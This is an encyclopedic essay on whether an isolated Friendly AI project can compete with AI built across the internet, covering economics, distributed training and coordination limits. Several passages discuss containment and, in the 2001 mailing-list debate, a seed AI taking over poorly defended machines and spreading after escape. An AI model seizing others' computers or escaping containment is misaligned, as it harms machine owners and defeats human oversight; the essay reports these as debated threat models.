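# Isolated development of friendly AI and competition from distributed AI on the internet

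## What isolated development and distributed AI mean

Isolated development means building an advanced AI inside one closed project, which limits who knows its methods, who can use the result and what the system can connect to. Some people hope this would make AI safe by giving a careful team time to get the design right and by containing its mistakes. An old objection is that isolation is impractical because others will build advanced AI anyway. The economic reward is enormous, and the internet offers more computing power, knowledge and users than any closed project could gather. Defenders of the closed project reply that scattered resources are of little use until somebody coordinates them well.

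Both "isolated development" and "distributed AI" can mean several things. A project can be closed in one respect and open in another, and the distributed AI that critics expect to overtake it might be one giant model, many small developers or a market of programs. The strength of the objection depends a good deal on which of these a speaker means.

### Friendly AI

The hope for a careful project developed around the idea of Friendly AI, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies the term to AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, from the point where the systems can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals through every later stage, perhaps far beyond human ability. The definition therefore excludes any safety method that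 relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since that method would fail as the AI improved. Yudkowsky told designers to assume, as a precaution, that nobody can forcibly constrain the system, so its safety has to come from its goals.

"Friendly AI", with a capital F, is a technical term. According to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry from the LessWrong forum, a Friendly AI need not be personable or even sentient, and researchers began replacing the term with "AI alignment" around 2015.

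In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute's approach in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In his summary, the institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to reshape the world according to its utility function, the score by which it ranks outcomes, and expected people to be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, so a function chosen without great care would almost certainly leave them out. The institute therefore wanted the theory worked out before the machine was built. Karnofsky doubted that theory could make the machine safe. Even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

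Yudkowsky also argued for starting early because computing power would keep growing. More computing power makes an AI easier to build, since brute force can replace insight, but it does not obviously make friendliness easier, because that depends on deep understanding. In 2001 he still thought friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a project that did this work would be only slightly slower than one that skipped it. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that crude search could match deliberate design. In that world, a project that skipped the safety work would win, and humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". Critics of isolation say the internet is producing something close to that world.

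By 2008 Yudkowsky had grown much less confident. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he admitted to himself that he did not yet know how to build a friendly AI. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better), and that a small group working on a harder problem with fewer methods was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky answered that a team cannot see what the problem demands while it is watching its rivals. The post itself suggests that people who raise this objection fear losing the race more vividly than they fear making the fatal mistake themselves. That may be true of them, but it does not refute Legg's estimate of the odds.

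### Four kinds of isolation

The definition of Friendly AI does not require a closed project. Yudkowsky published his 2001 design and asked for comments on it, and Karnofsky noted that whoever worked out the theory could pass it to other builders. Yudkowsky gave the case for a dedicated team in a strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, put online. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". How closed such a team should be is a separate question, and people who speak of isolating it may mean any of four measures.

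Isolated development can mean cutting the system off from networks. This is containment, which limits an AI system's channels to the outside world so that its mistakes or bad aims do little harm. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) accepted containment as an extra precaution during development but doubted that it would work as the main defence, because it sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. They also argued that if one team has built and confined a superhuman AI, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious.

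Containing an AI is a different safety strategy from making it friendly. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI's conscience should be the whole machine, rather than a module restraining a selfish one. A designer who achieved this would have little need to contain the AI, so containment is mostly useful before anyone can tell whether the design has succeeded.

Secrecy about methods protects a project's lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, but does not restrain the system. A company can hide how it trained a model while the model browses the web and talks to millions of people. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared and now builds decentralised systems, thinks this protection is weak. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* argues that a closed laboratory's lead depends on secrecy and that espionage erodes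 it.

A project can also restrict who may use the result. It might publish every detail of its method but keep the trained model on its own servers, where it can refuse customers or withdraw the service. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall those parameters once they are released.

The last measure is for a government or treaty organisation to give one body the exclusive right to build AI and forbid everyone else to try. Of the four measures, only this one legally restrains outsiders; secrecy may slow them, and the other two don't affect their work. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought the related idea of relinquishment, in which all parties agree never to develop the technology, was nearly impossible. Even if most nations adopted it, he expected computing power to keep growing until AI came within reach of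 states that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement.

A commercial laboratory that sells access to an online model keeps its work secret and restricts use of the model, but it has little containment and no exclusive right to develop AI. It can fairly be called "isolated," but its rivals are still free to race it, and a safety argument that depends on a sealed machine does not apply to it.

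### Training, running and connecting a model

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them against a large body of data. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a request. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a service with many users still needs a great deal of hardware.

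A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time and to the scale of computing used to train them.

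No single chip can do this work in a reasonable time, so developers divide it among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging their results. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second, and latency is the delay before the data arrive. According to *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, the usual methods for large-scale training presume latencies of a few microseconds and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that latency between data centres in different regions is often 20 milliseconds or more. That is thousands of times longer than the usual methods presume. The survey also notes that training tends to tolerate delay better than inference does, since no user is waiting for the answer. Engineers have used this tolerance to make distant machines exchange data less often, and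 the dispute is partly about how much such methods can achieve.

### Three kinds of distributed AI

Distributed AI is a loose term for AI that many parties build or run over the internet. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, uses the term for almost the reverse, techniques that spread one job over trusted machines in data centres. The broader sense is the relevant contrast to isolated development, and it covers three quite different arrangements.

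In decentralised training, many independent owners connect their machines over the ordinary internet to train one model. Each participant's machine or cluster is called a node. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on the largest such run up to March 2026, and the sum above uses its figures of 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and the model's results were competitive with those of centralised models of similar scale. Each participant supplied eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, not home computer hardware. *Agora*'s stated aim is to use thousands of consumer devices. In its design, each node holds only part of the model and no single party ever has the whole, so decentralised training need not produce an open-weight model.

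Decentralised training is a special case of distributed training, which covers any training of one model on machines in several places, whoever owns them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy discussions often confuse the two. They sort training runs by the number of sites and the number of contributing parties:

| Model | Sites | Who contributed the machines |
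|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | One | One company |
| GPT-4.5 | Many | One company |
| INTELLECT-1 | Many | Many parties |

The training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was thus distributed but not decentralised. Companies distribute training largely because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households. A closed project can use several buildings without losing secrecy or control, so evidence that training works over long distances is not in itself evidence against closed projects. Kryś and colleagues define "decentralised" more strictly than many others do, requiring that no central body coordinate the run. In 2025 they knew of no system that fully met this definition. The runs that people have carried out fit the looser definition, which requires only many owners connected over the ordinary internet.

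Open models support a different arrangement, in which many developers each adapt a released model for their own purposes, with hardly any need to coordinate. Someone still has to train the model and give it away, usually a well-funded organisation, so this kind of distributed AI depends on the generosity or strategy of a few large developers. It also depends on hardware, because running a capable open-weight model for many users still takes specialised machines that most people cannot afford. Kryś and colleagues therefore do not equate releasing a model with spreading its capabilities on a large scale.

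The remaining arrangement is a network of specialised agents and people, with no single model at its centre. Singh and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, imagine hospitals, firms and individuals whose software finds and trades data, computing and services directly, much as websites share the internet under common standards. Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher, had this general sort of network in mind when he pressed the objection to isolated Friendly AI. Goertzel is trying to build one, and he distinguishes it sharply from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can copy and strip of their safety training. He hopes that someone who copied a piece of his network would get the code without the shared knowledge and other agents that made it powerful.

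### The argument in numbered form

With these distinctions in place, the objection to isolated development runs as follows.

1. The reward for building advanced AI is so large that many parties will try.
2. The world outside any closed project holds more computing power, knowledge and users than the project does.
3. Outsiders can use those resources together, well enough and soon enough to match the project.
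4. No one can stop them from doing so.
5. Isolated development therefore fails: outsiders reach advanced AI first or at about the same time, and the project's precautions do not bind them.

Hardly anyone denies premise 1. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who wanted Friendly AI, relied on it when they warned that economic incentives favour speed over safety.

Premise 2 is probably true if it refers to total computing power. Yudkowsky granted in 2001 that the planet's networked computing power would grow faster than any single project's. Defenders of closed projects deny that the total is what matters. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead even after allowing for decentralised training, partly because those companies can adopt any useful improvements in it.

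The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which critics of isolation assert and defenders of closed projects reject. *Covenant-72B* is evidence for a modest version of the premise, since independent owners trained one sizeable model together. There is less evidence for networks of agents. Singh and colleagues favour such networks but list coordination without a central coordinator among the unsolved problems.

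People who agree about the danger disagree about Premise 4. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, a leading AI company, called in June 2026 for an option to pause frontier development, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms. Supporters of compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs, also reject the premise. Goertzel accepts it, arguing that a pause can be enforced only while advanced AI needs installations large enough for inspectors to find. He expects that need to disappear.

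The argument's final step is also open to dispute. It assumes that a closed project is pointless unless it finishes first or can restrict its rivals, but a project that only worked out how to make AI safe could still publish the method for faster builders to use. Goertzel accepts the conclusion and takes it as a reason to make the open network safe. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he calls that route "probably safer" than keeping AI under lock and key, but concedes that decentralisation alone does not fully solve any problem. In 2001, Yudkowsky held many of the objectors' views, including that outside computing power would grow and that a ban would be futile. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive as soon as possible after it first became possible for anyone to build an AI.

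## The case that the internet will outgrow any isolated project

In August 1999 a contributor to a futurist mailing list, known as Paul, put the case in its simplest form. He argued that if someone could write a protocol (a shared set of rules by which machines exchange messages) clever enough to use the internet's scattered computers efficiently, the result would always exceed "any centralized capacity" that a government could attain. Eugene Leitl (1999) replied that the internet's existing protocol would do well enough. He saw bandwidth and latency as the obstacles, and thought more powerful nodes or faster networks could overcome them. Paul had also conceded that a government could use the same protocol. He foresaw a contest among several builders, which is a weaker claim than saying the closed projects would certainly lose.

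Matt Mahoney developed the argument much further. He counted knowledge and users as well as computers, designed a system to combine them, and estimated the total cost.

### The internet as a seed AI

A seed AI is a program that can improve its own design and then use the better design to make further improvements. The plan for Friendly AI depended on giving such a program the right goals before it began to grow. Mahoney, posting on LessWrong as MattMahoney, asked whether a seed AI had "already been planted". He reasoned that intelligence depends on knowledge and computing power, and that the internet is the largest collection of both, counting the brains of its users (then about two billion) along with its billions of computers. He believed both were doubling every one to two years, partly because new users were joining but mostly because machines were getting better at collecting and indexing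 what people know.

At that pace, the internet's resources grow between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold in a decade, and a project with fixed resources would soon be tiny by comparison. But a closed project buys its chips in the same market as everyone else, and if its resources also double every two years, it would keep pace with an internet that doubles every two years. The internet outgrows the project only if it grows faster, and Mahoney gave only the internet's growth rate.

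He then asked where the internet's "reward button" is, the place where somebody has coded a goal such as making humans happy. He doubted that it was useful to describe the internet as goal-directed at all. If he is right, a designer has nowhere to write friendly goals, and the Friendly AI programme has little to offer about the system most likely to become powerful. He still thought the internet might grow into something people would not want, with human brains as an insignificant component. But the lack of a reward button also weakens the idea of a race, because an internet without goals is not a competitor. The closed project's rivals are particular people and firms who use the internet, and one of them, or some arrangement among them, has to put the internet's resources to work.

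Mahoney also doubted the careful project for a reason unrelated to competition. He wrote that Friendly AI is hard, because otherwise the world would not still be paying people $70 trillion a year for work that machines cannot do. The wage bill shows that machines lacked human abilities, but a machine could acquire those abilities and still have bad goals. His better argument is that if someone is clever enough to understand an AI's policy, meaning how it chooses its actions, that AI is too weak to be dangerous. That may be true of predicting every action, but people can often predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A spectator who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still be quite sure that it will win. Defenders of Friendly AI need only predict outcomes, although nobody has shown that they can.

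### A market of specialists

Mahoney proposed his distributed AI in 2008. In July 2011 he explained it on mailing lists about AGI by describing an application he called Mailpool. To its user, Mailpool would look like an email program without a "to" box. A person would write a message about anything, and the network would deliver it to the people and machines it was relevant to.

1. Independent owners each run a peer, a program that specialises in one subject. Since a peer can ignore everything else, it fits on a single computer.
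2. A user posts a message in ordinary language. The message carries a digital signature and a timestamp, so that any peer can check who wrote it, and the network has no general means of editing or deleting it.
3. A peer that receives the message answers it, discards it, or forwards it to peers that know more about the subject. It learns what its neighbours know by storing their messages and comparing new ones with them.
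4. Peers rank one another by reputation. A peer that trusts its neighbour will also give some trust to those its neighbour recommends.
5. A peer with a good reputation can charge for ranking a message higher, much as a website sells advertising. This future income gives its owner a reason to answer and forward messages now.
6. Owners may put any AI technique they like inside a peer. The techniques that give better answers earn more, and in this way the market picks the winners.

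Reputation matters so much in Mahoney's market because he assumed that the average message has negative value to a human reader. Storage is cheap and a person's time is expensive, so attention is scarce and people will pay to have others read what they write.

Mahoney's routing scheme also shows why peers must specialise. If every peer copied each message to two others picked at random, the number of steps needed to spread a message would grow with the logarithm of the network's size, and about 30 doublings would be enough to reach a billion machines. Messages would therefore spread quickly, but their volume would be a problem. If a billion users each posted ten messages a day and every message went to every peer, each peer would have to handle more than 100,000 messages a second. Mahoney accepted that copying everything to everyone would stop working as the network grew, and he expected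 peers to send messages only where they were relevant. To do so, a peer must estimate the mutual information between messages, which is how much a reader can learn about one message from the other.

Mahoney called this estimate "an AI problem", and it is the weak point in using the design to argue against closed projects. He told Joel Pitt (2011) and other developers of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, that a good programmer could write the protocol but that making the peers intelligent was much harder. The design offers a way to connect and pay intelligent programs once somebody has built them, but it gives no reason to think that scattered owners will build them sooner than a laboratory would.

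Abram Demski, an AI researcher who took part in the 2011 discussion, raised a different worry, that big players still seemed to have the advantage. Mahoney answered that large companies would keep their better reputations but lose their other advantages, namely access to more content and faster updates. Small players could join "just like anyone can start a website or a blog now." The comparison gives his argument little support, because anyone could start a website in 2011 and a few companies still dominated search. Mahoney himself complained in the same exchange that small search engines could not compete with large ones, which kept copies of more of the internet.

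Reputation is also open to abuse. In *Bittensor*, Yuma Rao describes a later, similar market in which peers score their neighbours' usefulness and those with high scores earn money. Rao concedes that such ranking does not by itself resist collusion, since peers can agree to praise one another, and adds an incentive scheme to reward honest scores. Mahoney expected a hostile network and relied on signatures to keep peers honest, but a signature only proves who recommended a peer, not that the recommendation was sincere.

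### The quadrillion-dollar estimate

The argument that no single project can succeed depends mainly on cost. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion. Most of that was the cost of collecting a billion bits of knowledge from each person, at the speed people can speak or type.

Ordinary figures for speech, population and pay give about the same total. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, after accounting for how predictable most letters are.

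| Step | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Speech at 150 words a minute | 15 characters, or 15 bits, a second |
| Time for one person to dictate a billion bits | 18,500 hours, or 9 working years |
| Average pay, if $70 trillion a year is shared among 7 billion people | $10,000 a year |
| Cost per person | $93,000 |
| Cost for 7 billion people | $650 trillion |

The calculation amounts to paying the whole world for nine years to describe what it knows. Computers and software come on top.

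Mahoney told the OpenCog developers that he could not afford to build AGI even with Bill Gates's fortune. He said it would take decades of global effort to make machines that could do the work the world then paid people $60 trillion a year to do. At a quadrillion dollars, or about 17 years of those wages, the project might still make sense as an investment for humanity as a whole, because saving $60 trillion a year is a 6 per cent return, but no company or government could put up the money. Mahoney compared the task to building the web, which nobody could have afforded, although by his account one person created the first versions of its basic protocols in six weeks. He therefore argued that a small team should write the protocol for distributed AI and leave millions of owners to supply the knowledge and the machines, each for private gain.

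This serious argument explains why Mahoney could see the economic reward as a reason to expect distributed AI. The reward is large enough to pay for the work, but only a whole economy can fund the work before the reward arrives.

This case depends heavily on the cost of collecting people's knowledge, which falls quickly the more that knowledge overlaps. A nurse in one hospital knows much of what a nurse in another knows, and textbooks already contain a good part of it. If 99 per cent of each person's gigabit is on record somewhere or available from someone else, the cost falls from $650 trillion to $6.5 trillion. Useful systems also need far less than the full amount of knowledge. Covenant-72B learned from 1.1 trillion tokens, which at about four characters a token is less than a millionth of the bits in Mahoney's total. The model shows that builders can make a lot of progress before paying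 the full cost, though it does not refute his figure for automating all human work, which it cannot do.

A single project might finance itself in stages for the same reason. One per cent of a $60 trillion annual wage bill is $600 billion. A company that automated a small part of the world's work could spend the proceeds on automating more. Mahoney expected his own network to grow this way.

Mahoney estimated the cost of replacing the entire workforce, but an isolated Friendly AI project has a smaller goal. Its founders wanted to build one system that could improve itself. His estimate applies to them only if one very capable machine could not take over the rest of the job, and he denies that it could. In his 2025 essay he rejects the idea that AI will cross a single threshold of human intelligence and then race ahead, because computers have long been better than people at some tests and worse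 at others. That is a fair criticism of the word "threshold", but it does not settle how much a machine that was good at AI research could lower the cost of the remaining work.

Mahoney thinks events have supported his estimate, since AI had been around for three years and had "yet to put a dent in the job market." One would expect employment to change slowly if automation cost a quadrillion dollars, but also if it were much cheaper and employers took a few years to reorganise their work.

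### A mind with many authors

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, had reached a similar conclusion without estimating cost. In *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, Humphrys (2001) started from the possibility that AI is too big for any single laboratory to complete. If the work is split up, someone must decide who builds which piece. He expected that researchers would never agree on what the pieces were, so he wanted a system that would work without such an agreement.

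He called it the World-Wide-Mind. Researchers would put their programs online as servers, and others would use them remotely without installing anything. A world server holds an environment, such as a simulated landscape with an animal in it. A mind server receives the current state of that world and suggests an action. When someone combines several minds in one body, their suggestions conflict, so an action selection server chooses among them. The whole combination can itself be used as a mind server, so a stranger can build it into something larger.

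Minds by different authors may share no language, so Humphrys had them communicate in numbers. Each mind gives every possible action a value, Q, for how well it serves that mind's goal. When the selection server picks an action, a mind's loss is the Q of its favourite action minus the Q of the one picked. Suppose a feeding mind values eating at 5 and fleeing at 3, while a safety mind values eating at 0 and fleeing at 4. A server that follows the highest single value makes the animal eat. A server that minimises the worst loss makes it flee, because eating would give the safety mind a loss of 4, while fleeing gives the feeding mind a loss of only 2. *Constructing complex minds through multiple authors* (Humphrys and O'Leary, 2002) sets out both rules and two others that use totals across all the minds, and describes the first working servers.

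In this example, the two rules give opposite results from identical minds, but the scheme doesn't specify which to use, so somebody must choose. It also doesn't ensure that the numbers are comparable, so an author who wants a program to win can multiply its values by ten.

Humphrys and O'Leary argued that AI had suffered from "not enough authors". Others had blamed slow machines, small memories or too little data, they wrote, but nobody had tried combining the work of hundreds of independent people. Existing practice was also wasteful. In *The World-Wide-Mind*, the longer draft of his proposal, Humphrys (2001) observed that at most a couple of dozen people had run programs on Cog, a well-known robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that robots of its kind sat idle 90 per cent of the time. Outsiders could test such systems in ways their authors had never considered. He thought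 isolated experiments would soon come to an end.

Humphrys's most awkward claim for Friendly AI is that advanced minds may be too complex for any one person to understand. He compared them to a national economy, in which somebody understands each part but nobody understands the whole. If that is right, a project that insists on understanding its design before building it may never finish, even with no rivals. But Humphrys was writing about the limits of one person or one research team of the kind he knew. A company can employ thousands of specialists, divide the work among them, and settle their disagreements. His argument shows that AI may need many authors, but they could all work for one company. The servers he proposed could also be quite closed, since an author could let others use a mind without revealing how it worked.

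Humphrys also did not think the internet was already becoming intelligent. He called comparisons between the network and a brain vague and unconvincing, and said a real network mind would need a network of AI programs in place of pages and links. On his view, Mahoney's two billion users and billions of computers are raw material for a seed AI that nobody has built.

Goertzel was bolder in his early writing about internet intelligence, where he held that the internet already had enough computing power for a global system that would surpass human intelligence in many ways. He imagined it running across tens of thousands of company networks and tens of millions of home computers, and using people's questions, answers and daily work in its own thinking. He thought the only thing missing was an understanding among technical people of how a mind could emerge from a network of machines. Closed laboratories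 also lack this understanding, so the gap is a large one.

Goertzel later raised a more practical question. In September 2007, when members of another mailing list were discussing software that would spread an AI across the internet, he asked what would persuade people to install it or trust it. Daniel Burfoot (2007) suggested offering free storage for photos and films, which the system would compress and scatter over many machines. Compression suited the project because a program compresses data well by predicting it well, and Mahoney had argued that compressing arbitrary data strongly is equivalent to AI. The offer might attract users, but it would not make their home connections faster. Three months later, John (2007) pointed to faster cable services in reply to Ed Porter, who thought the hard part of AGI needed far more bandwidth than a network of home computers had.

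Although Goertzel was a leading believer in internet intelligence, in 2011 he told the developers of his own system, OpenCog, that they could probably get all its key algorithms working together on single powerful machines or small networks. He considered getting the algorithms to work together the main problem in the way of AGI, and said the developers could rewrite the code for many machines afterwards. He now argues for a decentralised design on grounds of safety.

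### From a large total to a winning position

Each version of the argument bases a claim about who will build advanced AI on the size of a total, such as the reward. If machines could do $60 trillion of work a year, many people would certainly try to build them, but the figure does not show who would be paid. A reward that size would also attract the largest investors, and it would be a closed project's best argument for raising money. Scattered builders would collect the reward only if they controlled something buyers could not get elsewhere. In Mahoney's market that is a good reputation, which he admitted would favour large companies.

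The other total is the internet's stock of resources, of which a distributed network may be able to use only a small part. Suppose the internet has a thousand times the computing power of a closed project. If the owners of 1 per cent of it agree to take part, and delays and duplication leave the network able to use 5 per cent of what they contribute, the network has half the project's effective power (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5). These numbers are invented, but a real comparison depends on the same three factors, and advocates of distributed AI usually give only the first. Raising the other two depends on incentives and coordination. The internet's knowledge and users have to be discounted in the same way, and a closed project can often draw on them too.

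Some supporters wanted AI to be distributed whether or not economics required it, though they would have had no need to campaign for it if they thought it was inevitable. The P2P Foundation's *P2P AGI*, a short wiki entry, calls an AGI controlled by one organisation, particularly a corporation, a dystopian outcome and cites Mahoney's design as an alternative. It also says that one organisation will probably lead the effort in practice, and asks for substantial democratic input. Mahoney had political motives as well. In 2011 he said that a few large companies, and the governments that regulate them, should not control which parts of the internet people see.

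By December 2025 Mahoney no longer wrote as though a distributed system were inevitable. He says his concerns when he made the 2008 proposal were speed, reliability and the risk that one broken part could bring down the whole system. He now worries that "a few billionaires" will decide what everyone sees online, and he says it is too late to do anything about it. He does not withdraw the cost estimate or say that a distributed system could never have worked. He never wrote the first peer for his network, choosing instead to work on language modelling and data compression. That work began from his 1999 idea that a machine needs only to predict text to pass the Turing test, in which it must convince a judge that it is human. Companies have since built chatbots on text prediction, and the best known run on the companies' own servers.

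## The objection that scattered resources need coordination

A million machines and their owners can work on one project only if someone, or some set of rules, divides the work, carries results between machines, rejects bad results and decides what to build. A closed laboratory does this with managers, salaries and very fast cables. If the internet has no good substitutes for them, premise 3 of the argument against isolation fails, however large the internet grows.

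James Rogers and Yudkowsky had a long argument about just the machines in May 2001 on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists discussed technologies that might transform human life.

### A basement cluster against the internet

Spike Jones, a member of the list, had asked whether a seed AI built that year would have too little computing power available to become superhuman quickly. Yudkowsky answered on 25 May that the internet already had enough, much of it "poorly defended". He was imagining an AI that took over other people's machines, so he did not need to explain why the owners would agree to share them.

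Robert Bradbury doubted the figures. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and that the internet had ten billion machines performing a billion each, or 10¹⁹ in total. By that estimate, an AI would need one machine in a thousand to match one human brain, and he thought firewalls protected most machines. Even with that many machines, the AI would have no spare capacity to make altered copies of itself and discard the failures.

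James Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, thought the internet's total computing power was irrelevant because most problems, including essentially every plausible AI design, would run slower if spread across it. He considered a "basement AI" far more realistic for the next several years. It would run on a cluster of computers in one place and grow as its owner added machines very close by.

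Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying he would not want to begin developing an AI on the internet. But he thought a seed AI that had matured on a tightly connected cluster could rewrite itself to run over slow connections, since human programmers can already write distributed software and such an AI would be far more fluent in code than they are.

Rogers replied that this missed the point if the move would leave the AI less capable. As machines join a distributed system, its performance rises to a peak and then falls. With slow links, the peak comes at fewer machines. He said anyone could work out these limits with pencil and paper, and asked how an AI would escape them "without invoking magic". A clever seed AI would do the calculation and stay where it was.

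Yudkowsky answered that the AI could change how it thought, splitting off many independent packages of work and collecting the results a second, a minute or an hour later. He accepted that this would not allow the AI to have larger thoughts at high speed, but it could still have large, very slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones.

### How long a processor waits

To describe the problem, Yudkowsky used a ratio called S, which he credited, with a question mark, to Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the limits of future technology. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, defines it as

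S = length ÷ (signal speed × time for one step).

The length divided by the signal speed is the time a message takes to cross the system, so S is the number of steps one part can complete in that time. A brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to complete a cycle, so the brain's S is about 1.

| System | Message delay | One step | S |
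|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Two 1 GHz processors on different continents | 100 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 100 million |
| The same processors, exchanging results once an hour | 1 hour | 1 nanosecond | 3.6 trillion |

Sandberg gave the internet an S of about 3, but that figure fits steps that take a millisecond, like a neuron's. A 1 GHz processor runs through 100 million cycles in 100 milliseconds. Yudkowsky's own estimate ranged from millions to trillions.

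A high S does not by itself mean that a processor wastes its time, because the waste depends on how much useful work the processor can do alone. If it can do only a millisecond of work before it needs a reply that takes 100 milliseconds, it sits idle 99 per cent of the time. If it has an hour of independent work to do first, the same delay on the same network leaves it idle about 0.003 per cent of the time. This is why Yudkowsky said that nothing could be learned from S about how inefficient a distributed mind would be at the level of thought.

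Sandberg's work gives him some support. A later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates that a planet-sized computer could take only about 25 steps a second if it had to keep S near 1. It could avoid this limit by dividing into parts that each ran in step internally and exchanged messages more slowly. In 1999 Sandberg had compared this arrangement to the brain, where low-level systems react quickly and slower ones regulate them. He conjectured that much larger minds could be organized the same way, but nobody in the 2001 exchange had a working example.

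### The part that has to run in order

Rogers did not believe every kind of thinking could adapt to scattered resources. He summed up the limits of loosely connected systems as "scalability, integrity, stability -- pick any two". Roughly, a system cannot grow very large while also keeping its data consistent and its behaviour reliable. He assumed an AI needed integrity and stability, so it would have to give up most of its scalability. Work that took a basement cluster a day might take an AI on the internet years.

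Yudkowsky thought Rogers was picturing an AI as a single algorithm, such as a search tree or a neural network. He argued that a real AI would be a system of many components and could replace any that ran badly over slow links. Only thoughts that inherently needed a low S would have to stay on the cluster. Rogers answered on 2 June that an arrangement of algorithms is itself an algorithm. He argued that the parts of any AI would depend heavily on one another's data, and that any part independent enough to run elsewhere would have almost no effect on the core. He based this argument on Amdahl's law.

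Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, set out the underlying argument in 1967 in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as moving data around. Programmers might halve that share, but it seemed that the work had to be done in sequence. He concluded that the whole machine could run only five to seven times as fast, however many processors handled the rest.

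The law now has a general form, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, states as follows. If a fraction s of a job must run in sequence, a fraction p can run in parallel, and there are N processors, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + p/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one machine, and 95 of those hours can be divided perfectly among many machines. A million machines would finish that part in about a third of a second, but the other five hours must be done in sequence, so the whole job would run only about 20 times faster. If only 1 per cent of the work were sequential, the speed-up would be about 100. For a speed-up of half a million, the sequential share would have to fall to about one part in a million.

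Gustafson thought people misused Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, he and his colleagues ran three engineering programs on 1,024 processors and measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times. He explained that someone who gets a bigger machine usually takes on a bigger problem, so the parallel part grows while the sequential part stays about the same size. If a million machines spend 5 per cent of their running time on sequential work, they still complete about 950,000 times as much work as one machine could in that time.

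AI developers behave much as Gustafson described, since they use larger machines to train larger models on more data. But his formula measures how much work a network completes, and when a network is racing a laboratory to a particular result, the finishing time also matters. Some steps in training must happen in sequence however many machines are added, because each adjustment to a model's parameters starts from the previous ones.

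Neither formula includes the time machines spend exchanging messages, which produces Rogers's peak. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours on one machine and divides perfectly, but a coordinator needs one second to deal with each machine that takes part. About 1,900 machines finish in just over an hour, while a million take eleven and a half days, nearly all of it spent waiting for the coordinator. If the machines instead combine their results in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, a million of them need only 20 rounds. At one second per round, they finish the job in about 24 seconds. The peak is real, but its position depends on how engineers arrange the messages, and Rogers gave no calculation for an actual AI.

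### What the 2001 exchange settled

Ben Goertzel, who was then building an AI system called Webmind, sorted the tasks by the kind of machine that could run them. He thought conversation, perception and some logical reasoning needed a supercomputer or a tight cluster because they had to happen quickly or in sequence. In his best example of useful distribution, well-connected home machines could "breed" populations of small procedures, but they relied on a central server to test each one. Machines on a modem could search old log files for better settings. He had designed a framework for this distributed work, Webworld, but his team built only a crude prototype.

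Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan might be circular. An AI might need the internet's resources to become superhuman, but need to be superhuman at software design before it could use them. Finney allowed that an AI brilliant only at programming might be able to use those resources. Yudkowsky thought the question mattered less than it seemed, because software was more likely than hardware to be the bottleneck. He guessed that an AI able to take off with the internet's help would come only a month or two before one that could take off on the fastest supercomputer, and that after another month or two, the hardware its builders already had would be enough.

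That guess weakens the argument that the internet's size counts against isolated development. The list's main defender of the internet as a home for AI expected it to save only a few months, and he agreed with Rogers that the AI should start on a cluster. They disagreed mostly about what a finished AI could do if it got out, which matters more for containment than for who builds AI first.

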